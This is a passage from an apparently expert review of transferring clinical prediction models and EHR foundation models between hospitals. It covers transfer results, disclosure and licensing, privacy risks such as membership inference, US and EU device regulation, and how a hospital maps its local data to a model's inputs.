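The eight tasks were to predict death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, readmission within 30 days, and five abnormal laboratory results, such as very low sodium or very high potassium. The models made predictions at midnight on the day of admission, or on the day of discharge for readmission. They were compared with gradient boosting models, the kind XGBoost builds, trained on all the local data with counts of each patient's codes as inputs. The table gives the mean AUROC over the eight tasks. The last row is a simple average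 of the published results for each task.

| Model | SickKids | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, trained locally | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford network, unchanged, with a linear probe | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford network after continued pretraining | 0.901 | 0.848 |
| Same type of network, pretrained locally from scratch | about 0.90 | about 0.85 |

Used unchanged, the network had no statistically significant advantage over gradient boosting at either hospital, but after continued pretraining its advantage was significant at both. Calibration also improved, with the average gap between predicted and observed risk falling from about 1.5 percentage points with gradient boosting to about 0.5.

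A shared network seems to help most where a hospital has few cases to learn from. At SickKids, about two-thirds of the unchanged network's average gain came from very low sodium, which only 92 patients had. In Boston, all of the gain came from the two rarest outcomes, readmission and very high potassium. For long stays, by far the most common outcome, gradient boosting beat the unchanged network at both hospitals (0.866 against 0.815 at SickKids, and 0.831 against 0.792 in Boston).

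Guo and colleagues limited training to between 2 and 1,024 labelled examples. The pretrained network, used unchanged, had an AUROC on average 13% higher than that of gradient boosting, and continued pretraining raised this advantage to 19%. After continued pretraining, the network with 128 labelled examples, half of them from patients with the outcome, matched the mean AUROC of gradient boosting trained on the full dataset, which was more than 100 times larger.

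A hospital needs much more than 128 records to repeat this. The continued pretraining used many unlabeled local records, and the team still used the full validation sets to tune the small models. Rare cases also take time to collect. At SickKids's rate of 0.9%, a hospital would need about 7,000 admissions to find 64 patients with very high potassium.

Training on equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome also makes the predicted risks far too high. The team corrected each risk p with the formula

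p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − b′)/b′),

where b′ is the true rate of the outcome. If 1% of patients have the outcome, a prediction of 50% becomes 1% and a prediction of 90% becomes about 8%.

Continued pretraining also took less data and time than pretraining from scratch. With continued pretraining on 10% of the SickKids records or 40% of the Boston ones, the Stanford network did about as well as a local network pretrained on all of that hospital's records. When all the records were used, continued pretraining was 70% faster at SickKids and 58% faster in Boston. A hospital with enough data to pretrain its own network therefore has good reason to start from a shared one.

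Performance also depended on which hospital pretrained the network. The SickKids network had an average AUROC of about 0.78 in Boston, below that of local gradient boosting. The Boston network scored about 0.85 at SickKids, level with gradient boosting. Stanford's records covered more patients and a wider range of ages, so its pretraining data included more patients like those at each new hospital.

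### The Columbia benchmark

A larger comparison was less favourable to sharing. In *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) built FoMoH, a benchmark of 14 prediction tasks. They pretrained six types of foundation model from scratch, separately on records from Columbia University's medical center in New York and on MIMIC-IV. On each task, they compared each foundation model with the best of four conventional models.

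Pretraining on local records helped on some measures. With up to 100,000 labelled patients per task, the best foundation model at Columbia, MOTOR, had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the conventional models. With few labels the gap was wider, at 0.69 against 0.63. But MOTOR's probabilities were then less accurate, with an average calibration error of 0.08 against 0.04, so a hospital with few labels may get better ranking but worse risk estimates. Foundation models also had little advantage on conditions that affect fewer than 1% of patients. For a form of chronic leukaemia, the best of them scored 0.65 and the best conventional model 0.72.

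The benchmark also supports the argument for replacing many models with a foundation model. Preparing inputs and fitting the conventional models took 11 days of computing at Columbia. Pretraining a foundation model took 0.7 to 3 days, and fitting its linear probes took less than a day.

To test sharing, the team took a Mamba network that others had pretrained at Stanford and ran it unchanged on Columbia's patients, with linear probes trained locally. Mamba networks process long sequences with less computation than transformers. Across the tasks, the Stanford network did worse than both a Mamba network pretrained at Columbia and the conventional models.

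### Why the two studies disagree

The studies by Guo and colleagues and the Columbia team agree more than their headline findings suggest. In both, an unchanged network from Stanford did worse than a similar one pretrained on the hospital's own records. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026) found the same with a network moved from SickKids to MIMIC-IV. The best unchanged version had a mean AUROC of 0.815 over 13 tasks, compared with 0.842 for networks trained on MIMIC-IV from scratch. With all the labelled data, Guo and colleagues found a significant gain in AUROC over gradient boosting only after continued pretraining, which the Columbia team did not try. Guo's unchanged network was still significantly better calibrated than gradient boosting, and it had significantly higher AUROCs in almost all the tests with few labels.

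Studies disagree mainly on whether an unchanged network beats a conventional local model, partly because they used different conventional models. Guo and colleagues used gradient boosting on counts of codes. At Columbia, a similar model averaged about 0.72 over the 14 tasks, while the best of the four conventional models averaged 0.76. Much of that improvement came from inputs such as the highest and lowest values of each test over several periods. This 0.04 difference is larger than the unchanged network's advantage at SickKids or in Boston, so a stronger conventional model at those sites might have removed that advantage.

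Columbia also had about 4 million patients for local pretraining, more than either of the other hospitals, so the imported network was compared with a stronger locally pretrained network of the same type. The two Stanford networks had different designs. Even when pretrained at Columbia, the Mamba network averaged 0.75, slightly below the conventional models, so the imported copy had little advantage over them that transfer could have reduced.

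The tasks differed too. Guo and colleagues predicted events during a hospital stay or within a month of it. Eleven of the 14 Columbia tasks were new diagnoses within a year, or a first diagnosis of schizophrenia, among patients already at risk, which are harder to predict. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the imported network also did worse at predicting death in hospital, long stays and readmission, the three tasks that both studies included.

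Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues point to differences in how the hospitals record care. They report that patients had entries in their records on an average of 118.4 days per year at Columbia and 28.6 at Stanford.

But the Stanford patients had more laboratory tests per year than the Columbia patients (1,718 against 817), more medications (133 against 84) and more procedures (86 against 46). Stanford's records seem to pack more information into fewer days. The Mamba network processes events in order but has no explicit information about the time between them, so it might process records poorly when their events are spaced differently. The Stanford figures also come from a public sample of 6,739 patients, who may not be typical of the records used in pretraining. The difference in records is a plausible cause of the loss, but nobody has shown how much of it this explains.

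A hospital deciding whether to import a network should therefore test it with continued pretraining and compare it with a carefully built conventional model. It cannot yet predict the result from how similar the two hospitals are. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) notes that no study has systematically measured how much two hospitals' patients must overlap before adapting a network beats training a new one.

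### A Boston model in Chicago

In the two studies above, the hospitals trained the final regression on their own patients. Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for electronic health records*, also tested importing the regression along with the network. They pretrained a network with about a billion parameters on MIMIC-IV, fitted linear probes there, and ran both unchanged on patients admitted to the University of Chicago's hospital between 2020 and 2022. They also fine-tuned the network for each outcome, first on Boston patients and then on a small set of Chicago patients. The table gives the AUROCs.

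| Outcome | Boston, linear probe | Chicago, same probe | Chicago, network fine-tuned in Boston | Chicago, fine-tuned in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.902 | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.892 |
| Stay of over 7 days | 0.783 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Intensive care after the first day | 0.795 | 0.529 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Mechanical ventilation after the first day | 0.853 | 0.610 | 0.675 | 0.808 |

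Predictions of death remained accurate after the move, but predictions of transfer to intensive care fell almost to chance. Burkhart and colleagues explain that hospitals record deaths clearly and in the same way, while transfers and ventilation depend on bed availability, local policy and, in this period, pandemic rules for rationing care.

Differences in record-keeping probably also contributed. A Chicago patient's first day produced 405 codes on average, against 97 in Boston. The Boston patients whose records looked most unusual averaged 467 codes, and 87% of them were in intensive care within a day. Long records in Boston mostly indicated intensive care, but in Chicago ordinary patients had them too. The software for detecting unusual records flagged 9% of Boston's test patients and 48% of Chicago's.

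Fine-tuning on about 7,000 Chicago stays recovered most of the performance lost in predicting intensive care and ventilation, but it made predictions of death and long stays slightly worse. Those patients all first came to the hospital in the first five weeks of the pandemic (1 March to 5 April 2020), so the network may have learned patterns that did not last. Fine-tuning on a small local sample can make predictions worse if the sample comes from an unusual period.

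Other models transferred from MIMIC-IV have also needed some local labels. The *PULSE-ICU* (2025) intensive care network had an average AUROC of about 0.65 at outside hospitals without adaptation. On data from HiRID, a Swiss intensive care database, it reached between 0.81 and 0.86 after fine-tuning with 1% of the labelled patients. With 30% of the local data, it beat networks trained from scratch on the full local dataset, except on eICU, a database from American hospitals.

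### Networks trained on very large populations

Delphi-2M predicts which of more than 1,000 diseases a person will develop next and when. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained it on data from about 400,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a British research study. They then ran it on the records of 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing its parameters. It still ranked people usefully by risk for many diseases, though less accurately than in Britain.

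Delphi-2M's inputs probably helped it transfer. It relies mainly on a person's age, sex and first diagnoses, recorded in an international coding system that both countries use. It does not use the thousands of tests and drug orders that made the networks in the hospital studies sensitive to local routine. It therefore has less detail about a patient's present condition, and its Danish results are little evidence of whether a network could warn ward staff about a patient the same night.

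The largest networks trained on patient records come from the EHR vendor Epic. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models first called Comet, which Epic has since renamed Curiosity. The team pretrained them on 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients in Cosmos, a pooled database of records without names or other identifiers. The largest model has a billion parameters. Cosmos has kept growing, and Advocate Health (2026), a health system that joined it this year, puts it at more than 300 million patients and 18.3 billion encounters.

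Curiosity predicts risk without a linear probe. Starting from a patient's history, it generates many possible futures, one event at a time. The predicted risk of an event is the share of these futures that include it, so if 12 out of 60 include a readmission, the predicted risk is 20%. The same set of simulations can be used to predict many outcomes for that patient.

Waxler and colleagues compared the models with conventional models trained separately for each of 78 tasks, and the largest model matched or beat them on most. For readmission within 30 days, its AUROC was 0.770, against 0.717 for the best conventional model. The largest model did worse than the conventional models on every diagnosis task for patients being treated for high cholesterol, and the team does not know why.

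It also had the lower AUROC for five of six new diseases in the general population, possibly because of how it estimates risk. Each disease affected fewer than 1.5% of patients, and the team ran 60 simulations per patient. For a patient with a true risk of 0.5%, the chance that none of the 60 simulations includes the disease is 0.995⁶⁰, or 74%. Most such patients therefore get a predicted risk of exactly zero, and the model cannot rank them against each other. It had the higher area under the precision–recall curve for all six diseases, a measure that depends more on the patients ranked at highest risk. Running more simulations per patient improved its results but required more computation.

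Curiosity's training and test patients both came from Cosmos, so these results do not show how the model would perform at a hospital outside that database. For a hospital inside Cosmos, the model resembles the pooled models of the previous section, because it was trained on records from 310 health systems that may include the hospital's own. The evaluation reported results for all test patients combined and did not examine subgroups.

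Most hospitals cannot download it either. According to Epic's *About Cosmos*, only people approved by a participating organisation can have direct access, and nobody can buy it. In *Comet, a new medical intelligence for clinical and operational insights*, Epic promised researchers in the Cosmos community access from February 2026 and said it would evaluate each use separately before the model entered daily care.

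### Language models that read the record as text

A network with a fixed list of codes ignores anything not on the list. In *Tokenization Tradeoffs*, a network transferred from SickKids to MIMIC-IV had no code for 69.8% of the events there. General-purpose language models avoid this problem because they can take the record as text. An hour in intensive care becomes a line giving the heart rate, blood pressure and lactate level with their units, and a test that was not in the model's training data can be written out in the same way.

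Gupta, Delaney and Russo (November 2026) tested this approach on four MIMIC-IV tasks in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*. They wrote each event as a description, continued pretraining the 7-billion-parameter language model Mistral-7B on those descriptions, and then fine-tuned it for each task. They reported that it gave the best overall results, outperforming models built on codes and on structured data. Performance fell substantially when they replaced the descriptions with codes and kept the same network, so the advantage came largely from what the model had already learned about the words, and not only from its size.

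One set of vectors from a language model can also serve many tasks. In *Clin-JEPA*, Yang, Arora and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to read intensive care records hour by hour. They trained it together with a second network that predicts the next hour's vector from the current one and the treatments given. The resulting vectors served 34 prediction tasks and outperformed both conventional models tuned for each task and a foundation model pretrained on health records.

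*Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which vectors from language models matched or beat those from specialised record models on several tasks. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) describes a way to make training examples without choosing inputs by hand, using the earlier part of a patient's notes as the question and taking the answer from a later part. Training on these examples improved the model's predictions.

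All of these gains came from language models that researchers adapted to clinical data or whose vectors they used to train task models, so they are not evidence that a hospital can paste a record into a chatbot and trust the percentage it gives. Most of the training and testing used MIMIC-IV, so the strongest results come from one Boston hospital. Representing records as text removes the mismatch between hospitals' code lists, but not the differences in their clinical practice. A lactate result reads the same whether staff ordered it because they feared sepsis or because they test everyone on arrival.

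## Releasing a model to other hospitals: contents, licence, privacy and law

A hospital can reuse a model only if the developer releases everything needed to run it, not just the weights. The developer also has to decide who may use the model and on what terms, and assess whether the weights could expose patients in the training data. Medical device rules in both the United States and the European Union tend to be stricter for a model shared with other hospitals than for one used only in the hospital that developed it.

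### What the receiving hospital needs

| Item | What it should specify | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Every weight and the intercept, or the trained network | Nobody can calculate a probability |
| Input definitions | Meaning, unit and time window of each input, such as "latest creatinine in the past 24 hours, in mg/dL" | The model receives a different variable under the same name |
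| Preprocessing code | How the software rescales values, rejects implausible ones and fills in missing ones | Scores are wrong for some patients, with no error message |
| Label definition | The exact outcome and how far ahead the model looks | Local tests measure a different outcome |
| Patients and timing | Whom the model scores, and when | Staff run it on patients unlike those it was trained on |
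| Software versions | The programming language and libraries, with version numbers | The model fails to load or gives slightly different scores |
| Intended use and known limits | The decision it informs, the threshold, and groups in whom it did badly | Staff use it to answer the wrong question |
| Test results | Discrimination and calibration at each test site, with confidence intervals | The hospital has nothing to compare its own results with |
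| Worked examples | A few invented patients with their correct scores | The hospital cannot confirm that its installation matches the original |

Only about a third of the regression papers that Arshi and colleagues sampled gave the model's full formula.

Leaving preprocessing rules out of a release causes the errors that are hardest to notice. Suppose a logistic regression for sepsis has a weight of 0.8 for each mmol/L of lactate, and its developer gave every untested patient a normal value of 1.0. The receiving hospital doesn't know this and fills in 2.5, the average among its tested patients. The log odds for every untested patient rise by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, which multiplies the odds by 3.3, so a patient whose risk should be 5% gets 15%. Because most patients have no lactate result, the model overestimates risk almost everywhere, and the analyst may conclude that sepsis is rarer at this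 hospital. Lowering the intercept would correct the predictions for untested patients but make them too low for tested patients, who are often the sickest.

A foundation model release needs further items, including the list of codes the network accepts and the software that converts a record into those codes. The Stanford network tested in Toronto dropped about half of the coded events there because they were not on its list. In *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology*, a review of networks pretrained on microscope slides, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) similarly call open weights a starting point and ask developers to add the code, preprocessing details, input settings and evaluation protocols.

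They also want developers to disclose where the pretraining data came from. Researchers have pretrained many pathology networks on The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of slides, and then tested them on slides from the same collection. Without a list of the pretraining data, a hospital can't tell whether a published result comes from an independent test.

### Exchange formats

Two standard file formats let a hospital run a model in different software from that used to train it. The Predictive Model Markup Language (PMML), maintained by an industry consortium called the Data Mining Group, describes a model in structured text. It suits regressions and decision trees, and it can record simple steps such as replacing a missing input with a set value. The Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX), which Facebook and Microsoft launched in 2017, describes a model, such as a neural network, as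 a sequence of elementary calculations together with the weights.

Many researchers save their models in Python's pickle format. A pickle file often works only with the library versions used to create it. Opening one can also run any code hidden inside, so a hospital should not load a pickle file from a source it doesn't trust.

The larger problem is getting the right numbers into the model, and neither PMML nor ONNX solves it. An ONNX file may specify only that the model takes 20 numbers. If a hospital sends them in the wrong order, the model will still return a probability. PMML gives each input a name and a type, but a programmer cannot tell from the name "creatinine" which of a patient's nine creatinine results to use. Neither format includes the query that pulls those results out of the EHR, and each hospital has to write it for its own system.

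### What vendors disclose

*Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) examined the "model briefs" that the vendor Epic gave its customers for 12 of its most widely adopted models, including those for sepsis, deterioration and readmission. Four reviewers checked the briefs against a list of 220 items merged from 15 published guidelines on reporting models. The median brief reported 39% of the items that applied to it, with a range from 31% to 47%.

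That percentage makes the briefs look worse than they were. Of the 220 items, 77 appeared in only one guideline, and 28 were overlapping measures of performance. All 12 briefs covered most of the items that guidelines commonly request. The gaps matter more than the overall percentage because they fall where a receiving hospital most needs information.

| Item | Briefs that reported it, out of 12 |
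|---|---|
| Outcome, AUROC, intended clinical use | 12 |
| PPV | 8 |
| How the developer handled missing data | 6 |
| Sensitivity | 5 |
| How Epic updates the model or tunes it locally | 5 |
| External validation | 4 |
| Performance in subgroups | 4 |
| Specificity | 1 |
| Weights or most influential inputs | 1 |
| Calibration plot | 0 |
| Confidence intervals | 0 |

A hospital reading these briefs could learn how well a model ranked patients at another site, but not whether its predicted probabilities were accurate at that site. The briefs often reported a PPV, but PPV changes with the prevalence of the disease. Epic installs and runs its own models, so its customers don't need the weights as a hospital installing a published model does, but they do need calibration results and external tests.

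Epic's data scientists read an early version of the study and added confidence intervals, the treatment of missing data and details of the algorithms to the briefs. Disclosure then became legally required in the United States for a time. A 2023 federal rule covered predictive tools that developers supply as part of certified health software, which reaches more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. From January 2025, developers had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each tool. These included the tool's funder, training data, intended population, validation, performance and maintenance plan, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Developers also had to apply risk management to the tools.

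The government has now withdrawn both duties. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed this in December 2025. The proposal would have eliminated 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final rule cuts only 14, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026), but it still removes the disclosure requirement. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice from the congressional audit office, GAO.

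According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons for the change were that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments opposed the change. The California Department of Justice (2026) called it a step backwards for accountability and transparency. Other critics replied that the information was mainly for the committees that choose and oversee a hospital's software, not for doctors treating patients.

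The critics have the stronger argument. A committee can hardly decide whether to switch a model on without a list of its training hospitals, even though a doctor treating a patient has no use for one. But the rule never required everything a receiving hospital needs, and it did not apply to models that a hospital had built itself or copied from a paper. American hospitals can still write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and require updated ones with every model update, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. They should add worked examples and calibration results from named hospitals. A large hospital group can insist on such terms more easily than a small rural hospital can.

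### Open release or sale

Developers can publish a model for anyone to use or sell it as a closed product. Harish, Price and Aphinyanaphongs (2022) set out the case for each in *Open-Source Clinical Machine Learning Models*. They think open release is feasible because models cost far less to develop than drugs, and because medicine already has a tradition of it. Doctors have long used free scores such as APACHE II, which estimates the risk of death in intensive care.

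The strongest argument for openness is that anyone can test an open model. With closed software, only customers can run the model, and independent researchers have often found problems long after many hospitals had installed it. An open model also lets a hospital adjust the weights to its own patients, which a vendor may not allow. A free alternative puts pressure on vendors to justify their prices with better installation, support or integration with the EHR.

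Maintenance is the main weakness of free models. A vendor usually sells the surrounding software and monitoring along with the model, while a hospital that downloads a free one has to supply both or pay someone else to. Harish and colleagues give two examples of why monitoring matters from their own hospital, NYU Langone in New York. After an EHR upgrade, a monitoring system detected that some of a model's inputs had changed, and staff corrected the mapping. In the other case, a model that predicted death within two months overestimated the risk for a group of lung cancer patients. Between the model's training and its test on new patients, the FDA had approved pembrolizumab, an immunotherapy drug, and patients who received it were no longer at high risk of dying soon.

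Free models also seldom have good evidence behind them, because their developers can't charge enough to recover the cost of a trial. Patents protect models weakly, and keeping a model secret defeats the purpose of open release. Harish and colleagues argue that developing a model is cheap because hospitals collect the data anyway, but they concede that showing it works in other places is expensive. They suggest that public bodies provide shared test data for this, with the FDA as a possible host. Predict Breast is widely used, but its European approval still depended on a donation.

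Harish and colleagues expect American courts to hold open-source developers liable only rarely. These courts have hesitated to treat software as a product, and the model affects patients only through a hospital that installs or modifies it and a doctor who acts on it. The risk then falls mostly on the hospital and its staff. A hospital that buys a model can instead try to negotiate a contract in which the vendor accepts part of the risk.

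The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product. It exempts free and open-source software that a developer supplies outside any commercial activity. If a company builds an exempt model into its own product, the company is liable for defects in the model too.

A common compromise is for a company to turn published research into a supported product, as AgileMD did with eCART. The hospital can then call the company when an input breaks, and outsiders can still read how the model performed. A free version is usually enough for a short equation with well-known inputs if the hospital has an analyst to maintain it. For a model with hundreds of inputs, a supported product may cost less than maintaining a free one.

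### What a model can reveal about its training patients

A hospital that shares a model's weights instead of patient records may still disclose something about its patients. A regression that summarises thousands of patients in 20 weights reveals very little about any one of them, though one fitted to a tiny dataset may reveal more. Some other models store patient records by design, such as a support vector machine, which makes predictions by comparing each new patient with stored training records.

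Large neural networks are an intermediate case because they can memorise. During training, the network adjusts its weights to make each training record more probable, so it often fits those records better than similar ones it has never seen. Someone who already has a person's record can exploit the difference, in what researchers call a membership inference attack:

1. Run the record through the network and note the probability it gives to each event that actually came next.
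2. Do the same for similar records that were certainly not in the training data.
3. If the network predicts this person's record much better than the others, conclude that the person was probably in the training data.

Membership in the training data can itself be sensitive. If the developers trained the network only on patients of an HIV clinic, for instance, membership reveals a diagnosis.

Extraction is a more direct attack. The attacker gives a generative network the part of a patient's history that he knows and has it continue the record. If the network has memorised the record, it may produce a diagnosis that the attacker did not know. But a correct diagnosis does not prove memorisation, because the network can also infer it from general medical patterns, as when it predicts diabetes for a patient on insulin.

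Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, designed tests that try to separate the two, and ran them on a publicly available network trained on hospital records. The network leaked more information when the attacker already had more of a patient's record. This is fairly reassuring for most patients, because someone who already holds a dozen dated laboratory results has access to the record and little need to attack a model. People with rare conditions are at greater risk because fewer details are enough to identify them. The tests cover one kind of network, and a larger one trained for longer might memorise more.

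Developers can limit memorisation with differential privacy, a training method that caps each patient's influence and adds random noise. This lowers accuracy, and tends to do so most for small groups of patients, who have few records to outweigh the noise. Removing names before training makes patients harder to recognise at a glance, but a network can still memorise an unusual sequence of events.

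Models trained on hospital records are usually released under controlled access. PhysioNet, the repository that distributes MIMIC-IV, asks researchers to treat models trained on such data as sensitive and to share them under the same agreement as the data. Users have to complete training in research ethics, identify themselves, and promise not to try to identify patients or pass the files on. These terms protect patients mainly by making misuse traceable, since a signed agreement can't stop an attack. They also mean that an "open" model may not be available for patient care. Zhang and colleagues ask developers to state whether a release permits only research, or also noncommercial use, clinical validation or commercial development. A hospital should check that its intended use is permitted before its analysts spend months adapting the model.

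In the EU, a model's weights can count as personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant. Before publishing such a model, a developer should therefore run extraction tests and keep the results.

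### Device rules in the United States

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if it is meant to help diagnose or treat disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as an electrocardiogram.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
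- It supports recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and so need not rely mainly on the software.

A network that reads chest X-rays fails the first condition. For models that read the EHR, the dispute is usually over the last two. Under FDA guidance from 2022, software did not qualify if it gave a risk score for a specific disease or supported an urgent decision, which as written ruled out most clinical prediction models. Under a more permissive revision in January 2026, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided that it meets the other conditions. Alerts for emergencies such as sepsis are still likely to count as devices, because staff have no time to check the reasoning.

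The last condition gives developers a legal reason to publish their models, because a doctor can review a ten-input equation with printed weights far more easily than a neural network that a vendor keeps secret.

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. By January 2022, at least 90% had done so, according to Harish and colleagues, who note that open-source developers can also use this route. But someone has to act as the manufacturer, keep a quality system and report problems, and a free model often has nobody to do that.

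A significant change to a device normally needs a new FDA submission, which made it hard to adjust approved models locally. To address this, Congress authorised predetermined change control plans in December 2022. The manufacturer describes future changes in advance, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. Under the agency's guidance, a plan contains a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. The changes can be the same everywhere or differ between hospitals.

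A plan for a deterioration score might let the manufacturer re-estimate the intercept and slope at each hospital once at least 100 patients there have deteriorated. The protocol could require a test on later patients and a return to the old version if calibration did not improve. The manufacturer could then adapt the score at 50 hospitals without a separate submission for each. The plan covers only the changes it lists, so predicting a new outcome would need a fresh review. It also covers only changes made by the manufacturer, not those made by a hospital that retrains the model itself.

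Since May 2025, a federal rule against discrimination in health care has also required hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision-support tools use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. The rule covers purchased, borrowed and in-house models, so a hospital adopting a model needs the list of inputs even if no law now requires the vendor to provide it.

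### Device rules in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The manufacturer then needs certification from an outside assessor, called a notified body, before supplying the product to others, even free of charge.

Article 5(5) of the regulation exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses itself, and the institution needs no notified body. It must still meet the general safety and performance requirements, work under a quality management system, document the design and performance, publish a declaration and review experience from clinical use. It must also justify why an equivalent product on the market can't meet its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance.

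The exemption ends if the institution transfers the device to another legal entity. A hospital group that is a single legal entity can run one model at all its sites, but hospitals that are separate legal entities can't share one under the exemption. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed reforming the regulation to relax the conditions for in-house devices.

The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, classes an AI medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it. The manufacturer's duties then include risk management, checks on training data, record-keeping and human oversight. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the manufacturer's duties under the Act, though changes that the manufacturer planned and had assessed at the outset do not count as substantial. The 2024 text applies these rules to medical devices from 2 August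 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. Hospitals signing contracts that run past 2027 should confirm the date in force and state who will carry the duties.

A model that a hospital makes for itself under the exemption may also be free of these duties, because the high-risk class depends on assessment by a notified body.

### How the rules favour single-use models

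Suppose a university hospital in the EU builds a sepsis model and uses it on its own wards under the in-house exemption. A smaller hospital nearby asks for a copy. To supply one, the university hospital would have to become a manufacturer, pay for certification and take on duties under the AI Act. It can legally publish its training method, and the smaller hospital can then train its own model under its own exemption. But the smaller hospital has fewer sepsis patients, so its model will probably be worse than the university hospital's.

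The incentive in the United States is similar but weaker. Harish and colleagues expected little regulatory oversight of models that hospitals develop for their own use, and thought the same might hold for models that hospitals share for free and adapt locally. Commercially supplied models draw more scrutiny.

Treating transfer as a risk is reasonable. The staff who built a model know its inputs and can see when it goes wrong, but the receiving hospital has neither advantage, and the model's accuracy often falls there. However, the exemption rests on the assumption that a home-made model is safe enough because it stays in the hospital that built it, and most of the models that Arshi and colleagues found in clinical use had no published external validation. A rule aimed at the risk would require a local test on recent patients before any model goes live, whether the hospital built, bought or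 borrowed it.

Regulation can't explain most single-use models, however. Most of the models in Arshi and colleagues' sample apparently never reached a patient, so their developers never had to deal with a regulator. The rules matter for the smaller number that work well at one hospital and that other hospitals want to use. In one respect, the European exemption also discourages single-use models, because a hospital can no longer justify making its own model once a certified product meets its needs, however well its own model fits its patients.

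## Matching the new hospital's data to the model's inputs

Once a hospital has a model it may legally use, its analysts have to supply the model with the same information its developers used, but from a different record system. They find each input in the local record, convert its codes and units, and check that its value will be available when the model runs. They also rebuild the label and compare the converted data with the developers' data. Mistakes in these steps seldom produce an error message.

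### One row for each input

Analysts start from the developers' input definitions and write a row for each one. This invented example covers three inputs of a ward model.

| Input and its definition | Where the local record holds it | Conversion | When it becomes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest blood creatinine in the past 24 hours, mg/dL | Two laboratory codes, in µmol/L | Divide by 88.4 | When the laboratory releases the result |
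| History of heart failure | Diagnosis codes from earlier stays | Translate to the developers' code list | At admission, for earlier stays only |
| Antibiotic given in the past 24 hours | Nurses' drug charts, not doctors' orders | Group products by active ingredient | When the nurse records the dose |

A search for "creatinine" may return separate fields for blood, urine and dialysis fluid, and several that nobody uses any more. Analysts therefore need a clinician who knows which of these fields staff fill in. If the hospital does not record an input, the analysts should ask the developers how the model performs without it before filling the gap with a typical value.

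### A creatinine result in the wrong unit

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Some laboratories report it in mg/dL and others in µmol/L, and 1.0 mg/dL is 88.4 µmol/L. Suppose that a model built on µmol/L calculates

logit(risk) = −4 + 0.01 × creatinine,

and the new hospital sends it values in mg/dL.

| Patient | Creatinine in µmol/L | Correct risk | Value sent, in mg/dL | Risk returned |
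|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy kidneys | 88.4 | 4% | 1.0 | 2% |
| Failing kidneys | 353.6 | 39% | 4.0 | 2% |

Both scores look like ordinary low risks, and the model has lost almost all the information in the test. The opposite mistake is easier to notice in a regression, because a model built for mg/dL that receives 88.4 would give nearly everyone a risk of 100%. With models made of decision trees, the error can be hard to notice in that direction too. These models only compare each value with cutoffs, and 88.4 is above any cutoff set in mg/dL, so every patient gets the risk of someone with kidney failure, which may be a believable 15%.

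The error may affect only some patients if the hospital uses more than one laboratory. *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD* reports up to six units for creatinine in the data of an international kidney disease project. The factor for converting mmol/L to mg/dL also differs by test. It is 18 for glucose but 11.312 for creatinine, according to *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records*. That paper's data also contained units such as "??" and "77".

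Software can catch many of these errors by checking whether each value is plausible in its stated unit. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson (2026), in *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units*, applied this idea to 6.3 billion laboratory results from American cancer patients held by their employer, ConcertAI. They set an expected unit and a plausible range for each test. The software corrects a code, converts a unit or fills in a missing one only if the resulting value falls within that range. The share of results with the expected unit rose from 73.1% to 99.7%.

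That figure measures agreement with a table that the two researchers built partly from the same data, not with the original laboratory reports. Some of the initial mismatches were also harmless, such as a second name for the same unit. The researchers' ranges are suitable for checking conversions but not for deleting results. The glucose range is 40 to 400 mg/dL, but a patient in a diabetic emergency can be well above 400.

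### Why two hospitals code the same test differently

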